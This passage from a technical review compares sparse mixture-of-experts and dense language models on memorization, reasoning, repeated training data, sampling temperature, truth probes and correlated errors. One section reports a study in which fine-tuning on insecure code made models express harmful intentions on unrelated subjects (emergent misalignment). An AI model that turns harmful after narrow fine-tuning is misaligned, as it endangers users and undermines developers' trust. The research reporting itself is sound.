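These theorems cover a single layer that uses one expert per token and answers in one step. Real models can combine information in stages across dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps. The bound also leaves out constant factors, so it gives no minimum width for any actual model.

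### Memorizing with few active parameters

The same paper shows why extra experts help with memorization. Suppose a model must learn n random sequences, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels. A model with W parameters of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) different functions, so it needs at least n/c parameters. The same bound applies to a sparse model's total parameters, so using experts doesn't reduce the storage needed.

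They do make retrieval cheaper. Jelassi and colleagues construct a router that divides the sequences into K groups of about equal size, so that each expert has to memorize only about n/K of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the model needs

$$\text{active: } \frac{n}{K} + Km \qquad\qquad \text{total: } n + Km$$

The term Km is the size of the router, which has one vector of m numbers per expert. With a million sequences, vectors of 100 numbers and 100 experts, the sparse model would use about 20,000 of its 1.01 million parameters at a time, while a dense model would use about a million. The proof assumes random inputs, which a router can split evenly. Facts in real text don't divide as evenly, and a model must also recognize the same fact in different words.

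### Phone books and shortest paths

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. The sparse models had 8 to 64 experts, used 2 of them per token, and never dropped tokens.

To test memorization, the researchers trained each model on phone books of made-up five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and looked for the largest book from which it could recall more than 90% of the numbers exactly. The size of that book depended on the model's total parameters. Sparse models memorized as much as dense models with the same total parameters, even when they ran only 2 of 64 experts.

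In the reasoning test, models trained on a million graphs had to write out a shortest path between two vertices in new 50-vertex graphs. Making the models wider consistently improved accuracy, but adding experts did not. Accuracy rose with the number of active parameters rather than the total number.

The second experiment cannot show which part of a wider model helps. Depth and the number of experts per token were fixed, so active parameters could grow only with width, and a wider model also has wider attention. Under the path theorem, the gain would come from attention, but additional computation in the experts could also have produced it.

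### Knowledge, common sense and mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds for real text, Jelassi and colleagues trained 20-layer models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens. They trained one set on web text, encyclopedia articles and similar material, and another on mathematics.

Sparse models scored about as well as dense models with the same total parameters on five tests of factual knowledge, such as TriviaQA, but lower on nine tests of common sense and five of mathematics. Compared with a dense model with the same number of active parameters, then, a model with extra experts shows a large gain in knowledge and a smaller one in reasoning.

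All the models in a set trained on the same number of tokens, so the dense models in the equal-total comparison used far more computation. Jelassi and colleagues also compared models with equal perplexity, which removes part of this problem because such models predict text equally well on average. The sparse models still did better than the dense ones on knowledge, and about as well on common sense and mathematics. This is direct evidence that models with the same average error can differ in their mix of abilities.

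To test for memorization in mathematics, the researchers also compared accuracy on 6,319 problems from the training data with accuracy on standard test problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was larger in sparse models than in dense ones. Some of a sparse model's apparent mathematical ability may therefore be recall of problems it has already seen.

### Equal parameters, computation and data

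In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (June 2025), Li, Xuyang and colleagues challenged the idea that a dense model must outperform a sparse one with the same total number of parameters. A sparse model does less computation per token, so it can process more tokens with the same training compute. The researchers trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion.

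The researchers first searched for a good sparse design and settled on one dense layer followed by MoE layers with shared experts. They then varied the activation rate, which is active parameters divided by total parameters. The best rate was about 20% at each size they tested. Finally, they repeated the training text so that the sparse model saw no more distinct text than the dense one.

The table shows results for the largest models. Bits per character measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. Computation is in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

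| Model | Active parameters | Training computation | Distinct tokens | Passes over the data | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.48 billion | 2.86 | 68 billion | 1 | 0.4736 |
| Sparse, repeated data | 1.31 billion | 2.86 | 68 billion | 4.65 | 0.4590 |
| Sparse, new data | 1.31 billion | 2.86 | 316 billion | 1 | 0.4543 |
| Dense, more computation | 6.48 billion | 5.45 | 130 billion | 1 | 0.4594 |

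Under matched conditions, the sparse model predicted text better than the dense model, and it did as well as a dense model that used almost twice the computation. However, the dense model in the first row was at a disadvantage because it trained on only 10.5 tokens per parameter, about half of what a common rule recommends. The result at 3 billion parameters is more convincing because that dense model trained on 19 tokens per parameter and still did worse, scoring 0.4833 against the sparse model's 0.4757.

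Whether a sparse model outperforms a dense one depends on its activation rate. At 2 billion parameters, the dense model scored 0.4921. Sparse models trained with equal computation and new data scored 0.4857 at an activation rate of 20%, 0.4967 at 11% and 0.5048 at 9%. Many current models are much sparser. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, activates about 3% of its parameters, so these results give no reason to expect it to match a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

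Evidence about particular tasks is weaker, because Li and colleagues report task scores only for the dense model with extra computation. These are some of the scores after fine-tuning:

| Benchmark | Dense, more computation | Sparse, new data | Sparse, repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 31.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| DROP (reasoning about a text) | 32.3 | 35.1 | 30.9 |
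| MuSR (reasoning in several steps) | 36.0 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |

The sparse model with new data did better than the dense one on most of these tests, including mathematics, with about half the computation but more than twice as much text. The scores only weakly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that repeating data harms knowledge but has little effect on reasoning. Repetition raised the average of their three reasoning tests from 29.6 to 32.2, but only because the MuSR score rose while the other two fell. An MMLU score of 24.6 is also no better than guessing.

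### Reasoning and active computation

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) separated factors that *Mixture of Parrots* had varied together. The researchers independently varied the width, the number of experts (8 to 256) and the number used per token (2 to 16), and trained each model on the same 125 billion tokens. All the models had MoE layers, so the comparison is between sparser and denser MoE models.

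Adding experts steadily lowered the training loss and raised scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, which tests choosing a plausible continuation. Accuracy on GSM8K and its variant GSM-Plus rose at first and then fell, even as the training loss kept falling. Among models with few active parameters, the sparser ones did better on mathematics, but among those with many, the denser ones did better.

Nakamura and colleagues explain this by two quantities, one of which is active computation. When two models had the same training loss, the one that ran more experts per token was better at reasoning. The path theorem can't explain this difference, because running more experts does not widen attention.

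The other is the number of training tokens per total parameter. Reasoning was best at about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Knowledge kept improving as the number of parameters grew. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that too many experts leave each one with too little training data. If each token uses two experts per layer, the average expert sees 31 billion tokens in a model with 8 experts per layer, but only 2 billion in a model with 128.

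The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a guide to how large a model should be for a given amount of text, not a limit on training. When the researchers trained one model on a trillion tokens, more than 100 per parameter, its GSM8K score rose from 31.8 to 36.3 and its TriviaQA score from 27.9 to 53.5. They expect more data to favor sparser models, even for reasoning, but this run used only one level of sparsity and so couldn't test that.

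Developers usually improve reasoning after the initial training, so the disadvantage of very sparse models might disappear later. Nakamura and colleagues tested several ways this could happen:

- Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised GSM8K scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. Training on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same result.
- Generating 128 answers per problem and taking the most common one also raised scores without removing the decline. With still more answers, the decline shrank in models that used eight experts per token and grew in models that used two.
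- Running more experts only after training did not help. A model trained with two experts per token did best with two when it took the most common of many answers.

The last result suggests that a model has to learn to use the additional computation during training. The decline remained when the researchers removed problems related to GSM8K from the training data, although the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat.

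Similarly, among models with many active parameters, denser ones did better on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming problems. However, both the dense and sparse models trained on the same Python code four times. If repetition harms sparse models more, it may explain part of their disadvantage here.

Factors other than sparsity can also produce a gap between knowledge and reasoning. In models with a fixed 16 experts, changing the learning rate changed mathematics scores at the same training loss but barely changed knowledge scores. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models with different numbers of experts solved different GSM8K problems. Sparsity may not explain this difference, because Xin found that models with the same design but different seeds often disagree too. Attributing it to sparsity would require knowing how much the solved problems differ between such models.

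### Repeated training data

In a study published in September 2026, Jha and colleagues directly tested the effect of repeating training data. They trained dense and sparse models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total. Models with the same number of active parameters processed the same number of tokens, about 20 per active parameter, but the number of distinct tokens varied. For example, a model with 80 million active parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens, which could all be distinct or consist of 50 million tokens repeated 32 times.

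Dense models got slightly worse at 8 repetitions and much worse above 64, while sparse models got noticeably worse at 4. Sparse models still predicted new text better than dense models of the same active size at up to 16 repetitions, but worse at 32. The table shows average losses over five seeds for the smallest size. The sparse model uses 4 of 64 experts and has 244 million total parameters.

| Model | Training loss, no repetition | Training loss, 32 repetitions | Loss on new text, no repetition | Loss on new text, 32 repetitions |
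|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| Sparse | 4.26 | 3.17 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

At 32 repetitions, the sparse model fits its training text far better than the dense model does but fits new text far worse, which is the usual sign of memorization. On new text, the dense model typically gives the correct token 2.3 times the probability that the sparse model does. The standard deviation of these averages across seeds was at most 0.05, so chance can't explain the reversal.

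The pattern was similar for web text, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. Mixing in web text that did not repeat reduced the harm from repeated academic papers but not from repeated code, possibly because academic prose is closer to web text than code is.

The damage from repeating training data depended mainly on total parameters. Repetition hurt a dense model with 194 million parameters about as much as it hurt sparse models with 158 and 244 million in total, although the sparse models had only 80 million active. This suggests that a sparse model overfits much as a dense model with the same total parameters would, and that routing adds little to the overfitting.

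Jha and colleagues suspected the router, because its expert assignments settle early. They measured the share of tokens that kept the same top-ranked expert from one checkpoint to the next. In the smallest models, this share was about 60% a tenth of the way through training and above 95% by the end. An expert that always receives the same part of a small data set trains on the same few examples repeatedly.

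Tests of possible remedies suggest that the overfitting comes from the experts rather than from fixed routes. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a block's outputs to zero during training, greatly reduced overfitting without making routes less fixed. With enough dropout, sparse models did better than dense ones even at 64 repetitions of the training data, but dropout worsened results when there was little repetition. Adding random noise to the router's input had no clear effect. No remedy fully made up for a lack of new text.

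Repetition also made models depend more on individual experts. When the researchers disabled one expert at a time in a model with 128 experts, the typical increase in loss was 2.3 times as large after training with 32 repetitions as after training on new data. In a model with 16 experts, it was only 1.1 times as large. Dropout reduced this dependence. A sparse model trained on heavily repeated data may therefore lose more performance when a developer prunes it.

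These results fit those of Li and colleagues, who trained a sparse model on 4.65 passes over its data. The model did slightly worse than with new data but still beat the dense model, as one would expect at well below 16 repetitions. Jha and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text. Their models were too small for most question-answering tests and scored near 25% on MMLU, the level expected from guessing, regardless of repetition. Their study therefore does not yet show whether the reversal at 32 repetitions extends to how often models answer questions wrongly.

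### Differences in error that hold up

The best-supported difference is that, among models that predict text about equally well, the sparser ones tend to be better at factual recall relative to mathematics. Two groups found this with different training data, one in models of up to 2.1 billion parameters and the other in models of up to about 50 billion total parameters, judging by their dimensions. The boundary between recall and reasoning is loose, however. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as memorization, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as common-sense reasoning.

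It has not been established that sparse models reason worse than dense ones. They reasoned worse than dense models of the same total size trained on the same number of tokens, but the dense models used far more computation. With equal computation, a well-designed sparse model predicted text better than a dense one at up to about 7 billion parameters, but without task scores we can't tell whether it also reasoned better. All the models compared here are far smaller than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

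These differences may also have little to do with how the router chooses experts, since they mostly follow the number of total and active parameters and the amount of data. One could test this by training a sparse model that picks experts without a learned router, as the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4 do. If it showed the same balance of knowledge and reasoning, learned routing would not be the cause. None of the four experimental studies included such a model.

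## Comparisons of released dense and sparse models

Released models are larger and more useful to compare than the small models used in matched training experiments, which nobody deploys. However, a released dense model and a released sparse model rarely differ only in sparsity.

### Arithmetic at different temperatures

Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, asked whether sparse models lose accuracy faster than dense ones as the sampling temperature rises. At temperature T, the probability of token v is

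$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

where z_v is the model's score for that token. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply, and lower temperatures sharpen them. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 at T = 1 but 81 to 1 at T = 0.5.

Grover gave three models 240 short problems. Half were expressions such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7, and half were chains of assignments such as a = 3, b = 2, c = a + b, d = c + 1. Grover prompted the models to give only the final number. Each model answered every problem once under greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures, for 9,360 answers in total. OLMoE was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, while the other two were instruction-tuned. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in the last column, how often the greedy answer was only a number.

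| Model | Type | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Sparse, base | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dense, tuned | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 100% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Sparse, tuned | 30.4 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 58.8% |

Grover concludes that instruction tuning, rather than sparsity, determines whether a model withstands higher temperatures. Mixtral's steady score shows that a sparse model need not get worse. The evidence for instruction tuning is weaker because the only base model tested was also sparse. Grover acknowledges that separating the two explanations would require a dense base model.

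OLMoE also uses fewer parameters per token (about 1.3 billion) than Qwen (3.1 billion) or Mixtral (13 billion). Grover ran both sparse models in 4-bit form and the dense one at full precision. In Felicio's tests, 4-bit compression changed the chosen experts in about half of all routing decisions, so the sparse models probably did not route tokens quite as their released versions do.

OLMoE's decline is also small in absolute terms, from 14 correct answers out of 240 to an average of about 9. The scoring may account for some of its errors, because Grover counted the first whole number in each output as the answer. If a model first restated the problem as "(45 − 12) × 3 + 7", Grover would take 45 as its answer and mark it wrong, even if the model went on to reach 106. OLMoE almost always added text, so its score may reflect the layout of its answers as much as its arithmetic. Mixtral added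 text to about 41% of its answers despite its tuning, so tuning alone doesn't guarantee the requested format.

Grover measured only how much a model's overall accuracy varied between runs, and accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. Grover also ran greedy decoding only once, assuming it always gives the same answer, which is often untrue on real servers.

Even without these flaws, the experiment would be a weak test of routing, because temperature does not enter the router's calculation. It acts after the last layer, when the model's scores become probabilities. It can change routes only by changing the generated text that later tokens depend on, and a one-number answer contains very few later tokens.

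### Emotional support and model generation

Differences between generations of models can easily hide an effect of sparsity. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in short conversations with a simulated user who needed emotional support. Language models scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several qualities, such as whether the tested model held back advice when the user only wanted to be heard.

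Among 15 Qwen versions from four generations, the score correlated more strongly with generation (rank correlation 0.80) than with parameter count (0.57). At about 27 to 32 billion parameters, the gain between generations was 3.07 points. Comparing a recent sparse model with an older dense one would therefore mostly measure progress in training.

Among mixture-of-experts models, Huang and colleagues also found that quality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with total parameters and 0.77 with active parameters, and they call the effect "directional at best". The two counts tend to rise together, so such a small gap can't show which matters more. Neither correlation shows whether a sparse model does better than a dense one.

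Comparisons between different models can be misleading. For example, the researchers retracted an earlier claim that reasoning harms emotional support. They had based it on three reasoning models that scored about two to three points below related models that did not reason at length. The researchers then tested 11 models, each with reasoning on and off. None became significantly worse with reasoning on, and the average change was +0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.57). Other differences between the paired models must have produced most of the original gap.

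Sparsity has no equivalent switch, because a model has to learn during training to use additional experts, as Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest.

Small differences in these scores also deserve caution, because the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.40 with participants' own ratings in a set of real support conversations.

### How readable truth is inside a model

The clearest comparison within model families concerns the models' internal vectors, not their answers. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's vectors. One task was to tell true statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", from false ones, such as the same statement with the Marine Corps in place of the army.

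The researchers measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen false one the wrong way round. An error of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Within a family of dense models, the error fell with the number of parameters N according to

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where A and α are constants for the family. They then tested two sparse models from families that also include dense ones. The last two columns show the errors that the formula gives for dense models as large as the sparse model's total and active parameter counts.

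| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Measured error | Dense error at total size | Dense error at active size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.7 billion | 3 billion | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 25.8 billion | 4 billion | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

The formula can also be turned round to find the dense model that would match each sparse one. For Qwen3.5, the two dense errors imply an exponent of

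$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(0.089 / 0.028)}{\ln(34.7 / 3)} \approx 0.47$$

and the matching dense model would have about

$$34.7 \times \left(\frac{0.028}{0.044}\right)^{1/0.47} \approx 13$$

billion parameters. The same calculation gives about 15 billion for Gemma-4. Wu and Wei conclude that a sparse model behaves in this test like a dense one whose size lies between its active and total counts, and nearer the total on a logarithmic scale.

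Active parameters alone clearly don't predict error, since both sparse models had only about half the error expected for their active size. It is less clear whether they do worse than dense models with the same total size. Their errors were 0.016 and 0.015 above the predictions for that size, but some dense models' errors differed from their own family's curve by as much as 0.018.

The Qwen3.5 curve also comes from dense models of at most 9 billion parameters, so its value at 34.7 billion is an extrapolation. The error of a tuned dense Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters supports this extrapolation. It was 0.036, close to the predicted 0.032 and below the error of the larger sparse model.

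Differences between model families can matter more than parameter counts here too. Three other sparse models, each with about 3 billion active parameters, had errors from 0.058 to 0.092. Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B had the highest error, even though it has the most total parameters of the five sparse models.

A low error means that a probe can easily extract the truth of a statement from the model's vectors, but the model may still answer untruthfully. The statements test facts from a public database, so the sparse models' advantage over dense models of the same active size fits Jelassi and colleagues' finding that memorization depends mainly on total parameters. Wu and Wei tested the sparse models only on truth, and a probe for a different behavior might show another pattern.

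### Sparsity and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it express harmful intentions on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. They used two random seeds for all but one model. The table lists a model as affected if the copy trained on insecure code was significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code.

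| Result | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Affected with both seeds | DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B | None |
| Affected with one seed | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, Qwen3-30B-Base | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Not affected | Qwen3-30B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |

Both consistently affected models are sparse, but they are also large, with 671 and 235 billion total parameters. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, whose size the researchers had to estimate, the effect correlated with total parameters at 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that size matters more than architecture. They contrast their result with a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues, who found smaller sparse models less vulnerable to losing safety during fine-tuning.

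Total size fits the pattern better than sparsity or active size, neither of which can explain it alone. Three sparse models were unaffected. Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, was affected both times, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters, was not affected. But the study included no dense open model above 70 billion parameters, so a large sparse model might be vulnerable because it is large, because it is sparse, or because of how its developer trained it.

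Training does seem to matter. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same architecture and size, yet the base version was affected for only one seed. The fine-tuning data matters too. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code made all 12 models more misaligned, including the dense ones. The correlation with size rose to 0.90, but it has the same weakness, because the largest open models were all sparse.

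### Whether dense and sparse models give the same wrong answers

Two models with the same accuracy may fail on different questions, or choose different wrong answers to the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. For each of the 60,726 pairs of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

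They then estimated how much each feature shared by a pair of models adds to this agreement. Having the same architecture added 7.6 percentage points, but "architecture" here means the name of the software class that runs the model, which doesn't consistently separate dense models from sparse ones. The sparse Phi-3.5-MoE has the same label as the dense Phi-3 models, while the sparse Qwen2-57B-A14B has a different label from the dense Qwen2 models. The result is therefore weak evidence that dense and sparse models err differently. Many models with the same label are also modified copies of one original, so common ancestry probably accounts for much of the 7.6 points.

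Two other terms in the same analysis are more useful. One marks whether the first model in a pair is sparse, and the other marks whether the second is. The order within each pair is random, so both terms estimate the same effect. The estimates were 0.06 and 0.53 percentage points, and neither differed significantly from zero. Almost all of the 349 models are dense, so a sparse model is nearly always paired with a dense one. The terms therefore roughly measure whether a dense and a sparse model agree less on wrong answers than two dense models do, and there is no sign that they do.

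Judging by their names and labels, only seven or eight of the 349 models behind this result are sparse, and at least two of those appear to be versions of the same Mixtral model. The analysis also treats the pairs of models as independent, although each model appears in 348 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. The two sparse models whose names give their parameter counts both activate about 25% of their weights, a much larger share than in many current models.

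Agreement on wrong options also does not show whether two models miss the same questions. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 questions. If they miss 12 in common and choose the same wrong option on 6 of those, their agreement is 50%. It would also be 50% if they missed only 4 in common and chose the same wrong option on 2.

Kim and colleagues also report how often two models agree on questions that at least one of them missed. This measure does depend on how many misses the models share. In the example, it would be 21% (6/28) with 12 common misses and 6% (2/36) with 4. The two sparsity terms for this measure were +0.2 and +0.7 percentage points, so if anything the sparse models agreed slightly more with other models.

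Accuracy had a larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they chose the same wrong option about 5 percentage points more often than two average models did. A strong sparse model and a strong dense one may therefore make more similar mistakes than two dense models of average ability.

A fairer comparison would use a dense and a sparse model from the same developer and generation, such as Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It would measure how many more questions they disagree on than two similarly accurate dense models do. It would also need repeated runs of each model to account for variation between runs.
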